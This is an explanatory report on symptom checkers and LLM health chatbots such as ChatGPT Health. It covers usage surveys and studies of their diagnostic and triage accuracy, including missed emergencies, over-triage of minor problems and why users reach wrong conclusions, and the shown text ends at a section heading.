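# Symptom checkers and chatbot self-diagnosis: overdiagnosis, self-medication and the work of correcting patients' beliefs

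## What are symptom checkers and medical chatbots, and who uses them?

A symptom checker is a website or app that asks structured questions about a person's symptoms and returns a list of possible conditions, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. In this report, a chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Some chatbots are general-purpose, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some are built only for health. People use both symptom checkers and chatbots to work out what is wrong with them before seeing a clinician, or instead of seeing one. A person who settles on a condition without a clinician has self-diagnosed.

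Both tools also do triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where. A parent whose child has a fever at night does triage when deciding whether to give paracetamol and put the child to bed, call the doctor in the morning, or go to the emergency department.

### How a symptom checker works

Self-diagnosis tools grew out of diagnostic programs that developers first wrote for clinicians and later opened to everyone, according to *The Use of Artificially Intelligent Self-Diagnosing Digital Platforms by the General Public* (Aboueid, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a review of 19 publications. The Mayo Clinic's checker and the Ada app are two examples.

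A session usually starts with the user entering their age, sex and main symptom, such as a sore throat. The user then answers more questions, most of them yes-or-no or multiple-choice, such as whether they have a fever, a cough or swollen glands in the neck. In simpler products, the questions follow a fixed branching script. More elaborate ones recalculate after each answer and select the question that would best distinguish between the conditions that are still possible.

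The software relies on a knowledge base, in effect a large table of conditions and their symptoms. It often includes estimates of how frequently a symptom appears in a condition and how common the condition is at a given age. The software scores each condition against the user's answers. For a 20-year-old, a fever, swollen glands and no cough raise the scores of a streptococcal infection and glandular fever relative to the common cold. The user then sees a ranked list of conditions, usually with a short description of each.

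Separate rules often set the urgency level. Someone with a sore throat who is struggling to breathe needs emergency care whichever condition ranks first, so designers can make difficulty breathing a red flag that overrides the ranking. Because the questions, the table and the rules don't change between sessions, the same answers generally produce the same result, and a developer can trace why. Aboueid and colleagues point out that the user then has to decide which condition on the list fits.

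### How a chatbot differs

A language model has no such table. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it can continue a text plausibly, and whatever it has learned about sore throats is spread across those numbers with everything else. Developers then train it further on ratings of its answers. It writes a reply a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the conversation so far. Many chatbots can also search the web while writing an answer.

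Chatbot users can describe their situation in their own words. A person can type that their throat has hurt since Tuesday, that a flatmate had glandular fever last month and that they have an exam on Friday. A symptom checker's questionnaire has no field for the flatmate's illness. The person can also add a photograph of a rash or a file of blood results. The chatbot replies with several paragraphs in plain language that address these details, and the user can object, ask for a simpler version or ask what to take for the sore throat.

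The drawback of this freedom is that the chatbot follows no fixed question path. It may ask about breathing, or it may answer straight away. It works mainly from what the user thought to mention, so two people with the same illness can have very different conversations. The same message sent twice can also get different replies.

Developers try to train chatbots to do some of the things that symptom checkers are built to do. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians have commented on its models' output over 600,000 times, including on how urgently a reply should point people to a clinician. It scores the models with HealthBench, a test that compares replies with criteria written by physicians. A product can also combine the two designs, with a language model handling the conversation and a conventional engine doing the ranking.

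### From web search to ChatGPT Health

People used outside information to treat themselves long before symptom checkers and chatbots existed. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin reports physician Joel Selanikio's view that patients began bypassing doctors with over-the-counter drugs and online search, and that AI has accelerated this habit. Searching for symptoms online, nicknamed "Dr Google", returned pages that readers had to match to their own symptoms. Symptom checkers did the matching for them but limited them to a questionnaire. Chatbots, which reached a mass public after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, do the matching and also write an explanation. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, sees chatbots as a continuation of Google search with conversational answers, according to UC San Diego's *Why many Americans are turning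 to AI for health advice*. Search engines have also become more like chatbots, as many now include an AI-generated summary in their results.

At first people took their health questions to general chatbots. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, so that replies could draw on their own data. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) describes this as formalising what many users already did, such as uploading test results and asking about symptoms. ChatGPT Health opened to a small group from a waiting list, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Users could connect medical records only in the United States.

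OpenAI describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and suggests using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments or compare insurance options. But chatbots in general routinely suggest diagnoses, interpret laboratory results and advise on treatment, and most no longer show a disclaimer when someone asks a health question, according to *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, a New York Times story carried by Khaleej Times.

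The wider release came on 23 July 2026. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that adults in the United States, including those on the free plan, could connect Apple Health and records from supported hospital systems. Early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, so ChatGPT can now draw on connected data in any conversation. By default, it asks permission first. It might check a medication list when someone asks about a new symptom, or compare a cholesterol result with last year's. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, also lists Android's Health Connect as a source.

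At the July launch, OpenAI said that it would not train its models on conversations that use connected health data, whatever the user's settings. Under its *Health privacy policy*, updated on 19 November, users can now choose whether to allow this. Competitors offer similar products, including Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, Perplexity Health and Microsoft's Copilot Health (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, *Solidarity or Segregation?*, 2026).

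### How many people use them

The best figures for the United States come from KFF, a health policy research organisation that polls nationally representative samples. In a survey of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% had turned to an AI tool or chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%).

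That 32% includes uses other than self-diagnosis. Of all adults, 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a physical condition, 19% to explain a test result or diagnosis, and 16% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last figure is the closest estimate of how many people use a chatbot for triage. About 13% of adults had entered personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool.

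Of those who asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked but not followed up, which is more than half of those who had asked. Some of them may have skipped care they needed and others may have had a question that didn't require a doctor, but the poll did not measure how many were in each group.

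Use is growing. In a second poll, of 2,480 adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The 29% and the earlier 32% come from different questions put to different samples, so comparing them doesn't show how many of the people who tried a chatbot in the past year now use one every month.

OpenAI's own numbers are much larger. In January the company said, based on its analysis of de-identified conversations, that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT a health or wellness question each week. By July its figure was more than 300 million. These numbers include anyone who raises the subject, and the company's examples range from building a healthier routine to making sense of a lab result. A study of over 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot gives some idea of the mix. Barnhart and colleagues report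 that nearly one in five involved someone's own symptoms or condition.

The evidence is patchier outside the United States. *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance* (Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12,886 survey responses collected from 21 Arab countries in May 2024. The survey counted Siri and Google Assistant as chatbots. Of the 9,337 respondents who had heard of chatbots, 26.4% used them for help with health, which is 19% of all respondents. More than half of these users (54.5%) had sought information about taking medicines without consulting a physician. The figure for self-diagnosis was 44.1%, apparently only among users who filled in the Arabic form, since the English one offered fewer options. These percentages don't represent the region's population, because the team recruited through social media, the median respondent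 was 24, and two in five worked or studied in health care.

### Why people turn to them

The most common major reason for turning to AI in KFF's March poll was wanting quick or immediate information, cited by 65% of AI users. Of these users, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36% felt more comfortable asking in private, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. The wish for privacy predates chatbots. Aboueid and colleagues found in 2019 that people were more likely to use symptom checkers if they lacked access to care or felt their condition was stigmatized.

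Fewer people use chatbots because of cost or waiting. The price of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19% of KFF's users, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, the shares were 29% and 38%. Some specialties have waiting lists of years, according to Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. In KevinMD's *AI chatbots and patient safety need physician design* (2026), a physician recalls press interviews with Americans who could not reach or afford care, including a self-employed woman in Wisconsin who asked ChatGPT whether she could safely skip expensive appointments. Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, points out in Scientific American that people in that position may have no other source of advice.

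Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, builds on this in the commentary "Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First", published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2026. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) summarises its thesis that reliance on chatbots is a sign of failing access to care more than of a taste for technology. Shpiner accepts the warnings that chatbots make mistakes but argues that they don't explain the demand. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) quotes the line: "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available." In the interview there, Shpiner describes fifteen-minute visits and callers who work through phone menus only to hear that a doctor can see them in a week.

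KFF's data support part of this. If poor access to care were the main reason people turn to AI, uninsured people should use it more often than insured people. They do for mental health (30% versus 14%), but KFF found no difference by insurance for physical health. The numbers fit Shpiner's broader sense of availability, getting an answer now instead of next week, better than a strict inability to get care. OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours is weak evidence for the role of availability. A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for about three quarters of the week, so people who asked whenever a question occurred to them would produce much the same figure.

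Some patients also turn to chatbots because they feel dismissed by their doctors. One woman in the Khaleej Times story felt that her doctor had not read her question. The reasons KFF reports do not include this experience, and individual accounts like hers cannot establish how common it is.

### Terms for what can go wrong

In ordinary speech "overdiagnosis" can mean almost any unwelcome diagnosis, and several different errors disappear into the word.

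A false alarm is a suggestion that someone has a condition they do not have. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) quotes a dentist who sees patients expecting extensive work because a chatbot commented on a photograph of their teeth. The chatbot may have mistaken a dark stain for a cavity. The share of such suggestions that are false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among people with that symptom.

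People misdiagnose an illness when they mistake it for a different one. Clinicians and patients can both do this, and so can a parent who decides that a child's rash is eczema when it is hand, foot and mouth disease.

Overdiagnosis, in the strict sense, is a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the person. For example, a man of 80 has a blood test and then a biopsy, which finds a prostate cancer growing so slowly that he would have died of another cause without noticing it. A chatbot that suggests a brain tumour to someone with a tension headache has produced a false alarm, which is overdiagnosis only in the loose sense of too many diagnoses of any kind.

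Symptom checkers can also make triage errors. They over-triage when they send a person with a cold to the emergency department, and under-triage when they advise a person with appendicitis to wait until after the weekend to get care.

Self-medication means starting, changing or stopping a medicine without professional supervision. Much of it is routine, such as taking paracetamol for a headache. It also includes asking a chatbot which supplements help with constant tiredness and buying the iron tablets it lists, or stopping a blood pressure pill because it seems to cause dizziness. Barnhart and colleagues observe that a question about a medicine often includes a self-diagnosis. Someone who asks whether antibiotics help with burning on urination has probably already decided that the cause is an infection.

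## How accurate are their diagnoses and their advice on urgency?

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from vignettes, which are written descriptions of patient cases. Clinicians write each case and agree on the correct answer, usually a diagnosis or a level of urgency. Someone then enters the case into the tool, and researchers count how often its output matches that answer.

With vignettes, researchers can give every tool the same patient and include meningitis without recruiting anyone who has it. But whoever writes the case has already done some of the diagnostic work by picking out the symptoms that matter and describing them clearly. Real users forget things and dwell on the wrong symptom. They can also answer the tool's questions, which most vignette tests don't allow. And because a vignette ends with the tool's answer, researchers can't tell whether a patient would have understood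 or followed it. An Oxford trial with human users examined that step separately.

The agreed answers used to test these tools can be unreliable because doctors sometimes disagree about urgency. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 20 emergency physicians judged how soon the patients in 667 written cases needed care, with five physicians on each case. They disagreed so much on 217 cases, nearly a third, that the team did not assign those cases a single right answer. No tool could score well on such cases, and a test that includes them will count some differences of opinion between doctors as errors.

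### Conventional symptom checkers

Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. Half the studies used real patients and half used simulated cases. Depending on the study, the checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 19% to 37.9% of cases and among their top three in 33% to 58%.

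Symptom checkers did better on triage than on diagnosis, with average accuracy ranging from 48.8% to 90.1%. This is partly because a checker has hundreds of conditions to choose from but only about three levels of urgency, so a wrong diagnosis often still leads to the right advice. If it mistakes appendicitis for a kidney infection, it may still send the person to a doctor the same day.

Products varied widely around these averages. In a 2015 study in the review, researchers entered the same 45 vignettes into 23 checkers, and the share of correct first diagnoses ranged from 5% to 50%. Results for a single product also depended on the illness. WebMD's checker put the right diagnosis first in 3% of cases in one study and 53% in another. Two studies found that checkers triaged emergencies more accurately than minor problems, but WebMD's checker correctly triaged only 39% of eye emergencies,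 against 88% of other eye conditions. Wallace and colleagues rated six of the ten studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect. These figures are therefore rough, but they do show that no single accuracy figure applies to all symptom checkers.

Language models vary less in accuracy than symptom checkers. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed 19 studies of triage in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. Symptom checkers chose the right level of urgency in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, language models in 57.8% to 76.0%, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. The studies used different cases, so the comparison is loose, but language models' advantage over laypeople looks modest, and the two ranges overlap. The reviewers declined to recommend or discourage either kind of tool across the board.

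### The test of ChatGPT Health

The best-known test of a health chatbot is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January, starting two days after OpenAI launched it. According to their log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5-mini.

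The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, which ranged from a sore throat to acute asthma. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood results, pulse and oxygen level. The team gave each of the 60 versions to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying whether the patient was a man or a woman, was Black or of unstated race, had a friend or relative who made light of the symptoms, and faced an obstacle to care such as having no insurance.

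ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels, using Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) puts it at 56 medical societies' guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had one right answer, and the headline results come from these:

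| Correct advice | Scenarios | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

News outlets reported the result in the last row, sometimes inaccurately. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, written for British GPs, reported at one point that ChatGPT had under-triaged more than half of all cases, but that share applies only to the emergencies. Across all cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 9% and over-triaged 25%.

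The emergency figure is based on two patient scenarios. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has had only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is developing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two versions of each scenario, with 16 variations of each version, and counted 33 of the 64 responses as under-triage, 28 of them for the asthma patient.

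Those variations add much less evidence than one might expect from their number. One of the journal's reviewers objected that ChatGPT Health had not undergone 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race or insurance made little difference to the answer. The team also ran four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither percentage estimates the risk to a real user, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

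The asthma failures are still worrying. In the version with measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide level is slightly raised, which in an asthma attack may mean the person is tiring and failing to breathe it out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13 of 16 responses to this version. One response described the patient's condition as "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment, yet advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The explanations repeatedly mentioned that the patient could speak in full sentences, which seems to have contributed to the less urgent advice.

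Over-triage of minor problems was more widespread and depended heavily on whether the message included measurements. In cases that needed only monitoring at home, ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessary care in 34.4% of responses when it had measurements and 95.3% when it didn't. Most people who ask about a new symptom have no blood results to enter, so the higher figure is closer to their situation. Some of these errors are debatable, though. In one scenario, a young adult has bright red rectal bleeding, probably from haemorrhoids. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 responses, and many patients would want that advice.

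#### When someone plays down the symptoms

The researchers also reported that ChatGPT Health's advice shifted more often when the message included a remark from a friend or relative making light of the problem. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

The paper reports this ten-point rise as an odds ratio of 11.7, which makes it sound larger. An odds ratio compares the odds of a shift with and without the remark, and the team's statistical model compared versions of the same case. The advice barely changed in most cases, so the few where it shifted produced a large ratio and a wide margin of error, from 3.7 to 36.6. The practical effect was small in this test, as only about 3 of the 480 responses in this group fell below the range the physicians had accepted.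 In the cases with one right answer, the remark had no significant effect on under-triage. The finding is a reason to test for this weakness with more borderline cases, where the remark could shift the advice from acceptable to dangerous.

#### Warnings about suicide

ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a crisis-line message when a user may be at risk of suicide. The team tested seven scenarios that involved suicidal thoughts, and the message appeared unpredictably. For one patient who had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms and in none when the vignette also included laboratory results and vital signs.

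In the full counts, the alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. Alerts that appear almost as often for one group as for the other are seriously unreliable, but the difference is too small to call them "inverted relative to clinical risk", as Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described them to Mount Sinai.

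### How much of the failure came from the test itself

Pulse reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company added that it continuously updates the model. Healthcare Brew (2026) cited OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment in its coverage of the study. The findings still matter despite the disclaimer, because OpenAI's own HealthBench test includes emergency referrals and people will ask about emergencies anyway.

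The complaint about typical use is stronger. Each message told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information provided and to reply in a fixed format with one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. A peer reviewer pointed out that patients don't write like this and that a chatbot might hedge if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete vignettes were a best case and that ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real users' incomplete messages.

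Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

In the first experiment, they tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right level in 63.6% of cases under the exam-style instructions and in 70.1% when they replied freely to a message written in a patient's style. The difference was largest for asthma. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, both recommended emergency care all 25 times. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were right every time in both formats.

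An early version of the paper contained only this experiment and argued that natural interaction restores the models' triage accuracy. The team has since withdrawn that as a general claim because a second, more careful experiment gave different results. It used the 60 original vignettes and six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the same two Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. Two language models read each free-text answer and assigned it an urgency level.

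| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, under the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall scores barely differ, but the emergency scores range from 17% to 50%. This time, free-text answers looked dangerous, while answers restricted to a letter looked safe.

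This is partly because the four-level scale has no level for same-day care. Every free-text answer that counted as a missed emergency was rated one level down, at "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For the asthma patient without measurements, the models typically advised going to an urgent care centre or an emergency department within hours that same day, and the judges put this advice in the lower category. For the diabetic patient, the models recognised probable ketoacidosis and advised checking glucose and ketones at once, then going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. About 60% of free-text answers were conditional in this way. In a real conversation the user could reply with the reading, but the test stopped after one message.

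The experiment casts serious doubt on the 52% figure as an estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only the plainest of the 16 variants of each vignette, so even for ChatGPT Health the comparable result is one miss in four.

However, format can't explain all of the results. Under the original instructions, including the letters, all six newer models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in every run, but ChatGPT Health did not when given the same message. If the emergency label is right, the January product made a mistake that better models avoid. One co-author, the physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, doubted the label, but the consensus of three physicians and two asthma guidelines support it. Doubt is more reasonable for the version without measurements, because the newer models also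 tended to place that patient below emergency level in every format.

The paper notes that its results can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it, because each format drew a fresh answer from the model.

#### A larger test of the same problem

AcuityBench combines the ChatGPT Health vignettes with online forum posts, patient messages and other cases, and it has many more emergencies. In 262 of its 527 cases with one clear answer, the patient should go to the emergency department. Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models on these cases, once requiring them to choose an urgency level and once in conversation.

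In conversation, the models generally overstated urgency less often but missed more urgent problems than in the forced-choice format. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best forced-choice score, with 85.3% of cases right and 7.1% under-triaged. In conversation, it got 71.9% right and under-triaged 25.6%. GPT-5.4 got 77.2% right in both formats, but in conversation its under-triage rose from 8.5% to 17.8% and its over-triage fell from 14.2% to 4.9%.

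Here, too, another language model had to infer the urgency from the prose, and some of the apparent under-triage may come from that step. But patients have to make the same inference. If a careful judge can't tell whether "get this looked at today" means leaving for the hospital now, a patient may not be able to either. Vague wording is therefore a fault in the advice as well as a problem for researchers trying to measure it.

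### Minor problems and the habit of advising a doctor's visit

The finding about minor problems has held up better than the emergency figure. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 messages to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. It under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, and remarks that played down the symptoms had no measurable effect on it. But it over-triaged 68.0% of cases that needed only monitoring at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%.

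OpenEvidence also declined to choose an urgency level in 65 responses, all for patients with minor or routine problems and no measurements. A physician can then get the missing information, but someone at home may be no better off than before. The emergency result again comes from only two scenarios, and most patients wouldn't use a tool made for physicians, so the test mainly shows that a different system can fail on a different part of the same test.

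Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, examined this tendency across OpenAI's models. Their 45 vignettes came from real people who had described their symptoms online to ask whether they needed care. Two physicians agreed that 2 cases were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor but not urgently, and 13 would get better on their own. This mix was meant to match what people actually ask about. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave each case to each of 22 models ten times.

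The most accurate model was o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, which got 74% of answers right, and the least accurate was GPT-4.1 nano, with 44%. Newer models were no better on average. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, which the team tested in January 2026, made 217 errors in 450 answers, an accuracy of about 52%. All but one of those errors were over-triage, and the model almost never told anyone to stay at home.

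The larger models were typically around 70% accurate, but a tool that recognised the two emergencies and told everyone else to see a doctor would score 71% on these vignettes. Such a tool would never help anyone decide to stay at home, and Kopka and colleagues note that laypeople usually recognise emergencies but have more trouble judging when they can safely look after themselves. Only two of the models, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, were better than laypeople at identifying self-care cases, and even o4-mini-high identified just 48% of them.

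Erring on the side of caution is sensible up to a point, since a needless appointment usually does less harm than a missed emergency. It is uncertain how far the models' caution carries over to ordinary conversation, because Kopka and colleagues made them pick from three levels, and the AcuityBench models over-triaged more when forced to choose. Still, *Chatbot versagt im Lotsendienst*, an October 2026 article in the magazine of the German health insurer AOK, reported that language models almost always advise a visit to the doctor.

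When sent the same message repeatedly, the o4-mini-high model was right on some attempts and wrong on others for 20 of the 45 cases. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of the ten answers to each case raised accuracy by four percentage points on average. They warn users against trying this, because someone who keeps asking until the chatbot says to stay at home might not go to hospital when they need to. The test could not measure that danger because only two of the cases were emergencies.

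### Naming the condition

Recent tests have mostly scored chatbots' advice on urgency, so there is less evidence on their diagnoses. According to Kopka and colleagues, earlier studies found moderate to high accuracy when ChatGPT diagnosed symptoms. Answers in the urgency tests also suggest that a chatbot can recognise an illness and still misjudge what to do about it. In one response that Ramaswamy and colleagues counted as a missed emergency, ChatGPT Health correctly told the diabetic patient that the results looked like early or mild ketoacidosis, but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

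This patient was easy to diagnose because they had known type 1 diabetes and laboratory results that met the formal criteria. A user with tiredness and a vague stomach ache is harder to diagnose, so success on textbook cases may not carry over to such users.

Diagnosis from photographs is a separate skill. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which an AI model identified skin cancer more accurately than less experienced clinicians but less accurately than expert dermatologists. The study tested a research model, so its results don't show how accurate a phone app for checking moles is.

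### Results from the summer of 2026

The most recent models with detailed scores are ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested them through the chatbots' public websites in the first half of July 2026. They asked 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, a third of them about emergencies, and let the chatbots answer in ordinary prose. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

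| Model (July 2026) | Acceptable answers | Major safety errors | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 6.0% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 10.0% | 22% |

Comparing ChatGPT-5.5's 8% with the 52% from January doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different patients, scales and forms of answer. The July test has some advantages. It included 50 emergency questions, while the January figure rested on two scenarios. Its answers were in the form that users see, and physicians judged them against a range of acceptable advice for each question.

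On those terms, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough for 4 of the 50 emergencies, and Grok 4.1 for 11. Xiao and colleagues covered only respiratory medicine and deliberately included far more emergencies than a chatbot would normally get, so these rates apply to respiratory emergencies and not to everyday questions. When the researchers repeated every question in a new conversation, ChatGPT-5.5's clinical advice was consistent for 94.0% of questions and Grok 4.1's for 84.7%.

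The German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest got similar results the same summer when it gave typical symptoms to five chatbots. ChatGPT did best, according to Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026), but readers were advised not to rely on its answers.

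## Why do users reach wrong conclusions when the tool knows the right one?

A person who consults a chatbot at home has to decide what to type, read the reply, choose between the conditions it mentions and then act. The randomized trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) shows at which of these steps people lose the right answer.

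### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten cases that someone might face at home, from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. They revised each case until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the team combined their lists into a set of acceptable answers. The cases also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

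Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. In each of up to two cases, participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The team collected 600 answers per group.

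The researchers also gave the full text of every case directly to the models and searched the users' conversations for any mention of an acceptable condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
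| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when they had the full text. That fell to between 66% and 73% when a person did the typing, and Command R+, the weakest of the three on the full text, did best. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' final answers included a relevant condition, so about half or more of the people whose chatbot had mentioned one left it out.

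The models did worse in dialogue, but much of the drop from 94.9% to 34.5% happened after the right condition had appeared on the screen. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes the whole drop as a decline in the models' performance.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than the chatbot users', and it named one in a little under half of its answers. The trial doesn't establish why the control group did better, but one possible reason is that many people in it used the NHS website, where the text stays the same however someone phrases their question.

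Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. A longer answer was therefore more likely to be right, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group.

Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Even with the full text, the models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time, so accuracy had less room to fall here when people used them.

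### Details that never reach the chatbot

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but the other nine didn't.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes a participant whose case was gallstones. The participant told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, which was reasonable given the message, but the missing details would have pointed to gallstones.

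These participants had the patient's symptoms in front of them in writing. A real patient has to notice the symptoms first, and may not know that pain under the right ribs means something different from pain in the middle. Khaleej Times reports a case in which leaving out details could have been dangerous. An older woman was in hospital with breathing trouble, and a relative who was relying on ChatGPT wanted the staff to give her more fluids. Her doctors believed that fluid was already building up in her lungs. Benjamin Tolchin, a Yale neurologist and bioethicist who consulted on the case, suspected that the relative had not told ChatGPT about this or about her history of heart failure. Tolchin hadn't seen the conversation, but his guess fits what the Oxford team found in its transcripts.

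Doctors fill such gaps by asking questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that language models are poorly prepared to do this because their basic training teaches them to continue the text they have and doesn't teach them to detect missing information. This argument rests on how training works, not on experimental results, and it can't be the whole explanation, because some chatbots in the Oxford trial did ask questions, though not reliably.

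### Two messages about the same headache

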